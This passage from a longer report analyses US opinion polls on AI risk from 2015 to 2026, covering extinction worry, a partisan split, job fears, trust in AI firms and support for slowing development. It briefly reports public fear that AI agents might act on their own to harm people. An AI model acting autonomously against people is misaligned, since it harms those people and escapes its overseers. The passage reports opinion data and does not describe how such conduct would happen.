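Present harms worried many more people than extinction did. In a later YouGov survey about technology in general, 84% were concerned about its effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy, while 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race. Even if talk of extinction had distracted the public from misinformation and privacy, most people were still concerned about them.

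### Whether worry has grown

Poll answers depend so much on a question's wording that only asking the same question repeatedly can show a trend. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on opinions about AI are rare. Much of the difference between the 55% in a 2023 Monmouth University poll and the 73% in Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, for example, could come from wording.

Monmouth asked in 2015, and again in January 2023, whether people were worried that artificially intelligent machines could one day pose a risk to the human race's existence. The worried share rose from 44% to 55%. The second poll came before the Bing transcripts, the pause letter and Hinton's resignation, so they cannot have caused the increase, but ChatGPT, which had been available for two months, might have. The two polls were almost eight years apart, so they don't show when opinion changed.

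YouGov has repeated its question about the end of the human race more often. The figure fell from 46% in 2023 to what MarketingProfs reports as 36% in a YouGov survey of 1,110 adults in late 2024. AI improved quickly over that period, so more capable AI does not automatically make people more worried. Some of the fall may come from the order of questions, since people in 2023 had just answered two others. YouGov found that concern rose again after March 2025.

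By 2026 the increase had divided Americans politically. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares the results with those of 2023:

| Concerned that AI will end the human race | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42% | 61% |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% |

News coverage alone does not explain this division well. In the 27-country count, right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-leaning ones did, yet it was liberals who became more worried. The count stopped in 2024, however, and coverage may have changed since. A more likely cause is that President Trump's government began promoting rapid AI development in 2025, which gave liberals a reason to distrust the technology and conservatives a reason to worry less. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar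 division in September, when 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

Worry about nearer harms grew as well. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). McClain and Park (2026) link young adults' growing concern about AI to jobs. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27% in a year, though it was still higher than in 2023 and 2024 (Gallup, 2026).

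Fear of extinction from AI and fear for jobs both increased between 2025 and 2026. If people had a fixed amount of worry about AI, more fear of extinction should have meant less fear for jobs. The increase in both agrees with the Zurich experiments, but it is weaker evidence, because people may have become more suspicious of everything to do with AI.

### September and October 2026

Several pollsters surveyed the public within weeks of Coxon's resignation. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow development but not stop it.

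Coverage of a Politico poll shows how a headline can exaggerate results. Landymore's (2026) headline, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, uses "terrified", a much stronger word than most pollsters would choose. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), apparently about the same poll, says that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk, which does not necessarily mean they were terrified.

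The most useful question for comparing this report's two scenarios came from Quinnipiac, which asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two per cent chose humans and 33% chose agents, even though the poll came soon after a month of warnings about agents. This is consistent with the 73%, since people can worry about both but more about one.

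The 52% also does not measure fear of an engineered pandemic, since people who chose human misuse may have been thinking of war, fraud or surveillance. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Americans could choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. Nuclear war got 55%, climate change 34% and a pandemic 26%, but the question did not mention who or what might start the pandemic. Neither poll separately measures fear that AI could help somebody make a pathogen.

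The September warnings seem to have had little effect on people's overall judgement of AI. Fifty-three per cent told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and the pollsters noted that this had barely changed since March. The break-ins, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's letter all came between the two polls. A question about daily life may be a poor measure of their effect, but it is one of the few that the same pollster asked before and after them.

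Support for caution was broad. When Quinnipiac offered respondents four choices about the pace of AI development, 47% wanted companies to slow down and another 30% wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Eighty-six per cent supported independent safety standards even if these delayed progress.

Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports similar results from a survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. Between 24 and 28 September, 64% said AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, and eight in ten wanted it to prioritise protecting workers. Respondents did not have to choose between the two, so the survey doesn't show which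 they would put first.

Many Americans shared these worries without trusting the people issuing the warnings. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and 73% were concerned about human survival, so at least 47% held both views. Americans had little confidence in politicians either. According to Labow, 31% approved of how Trump was dealing with AI, and 39% trusted neither party to handle it well.
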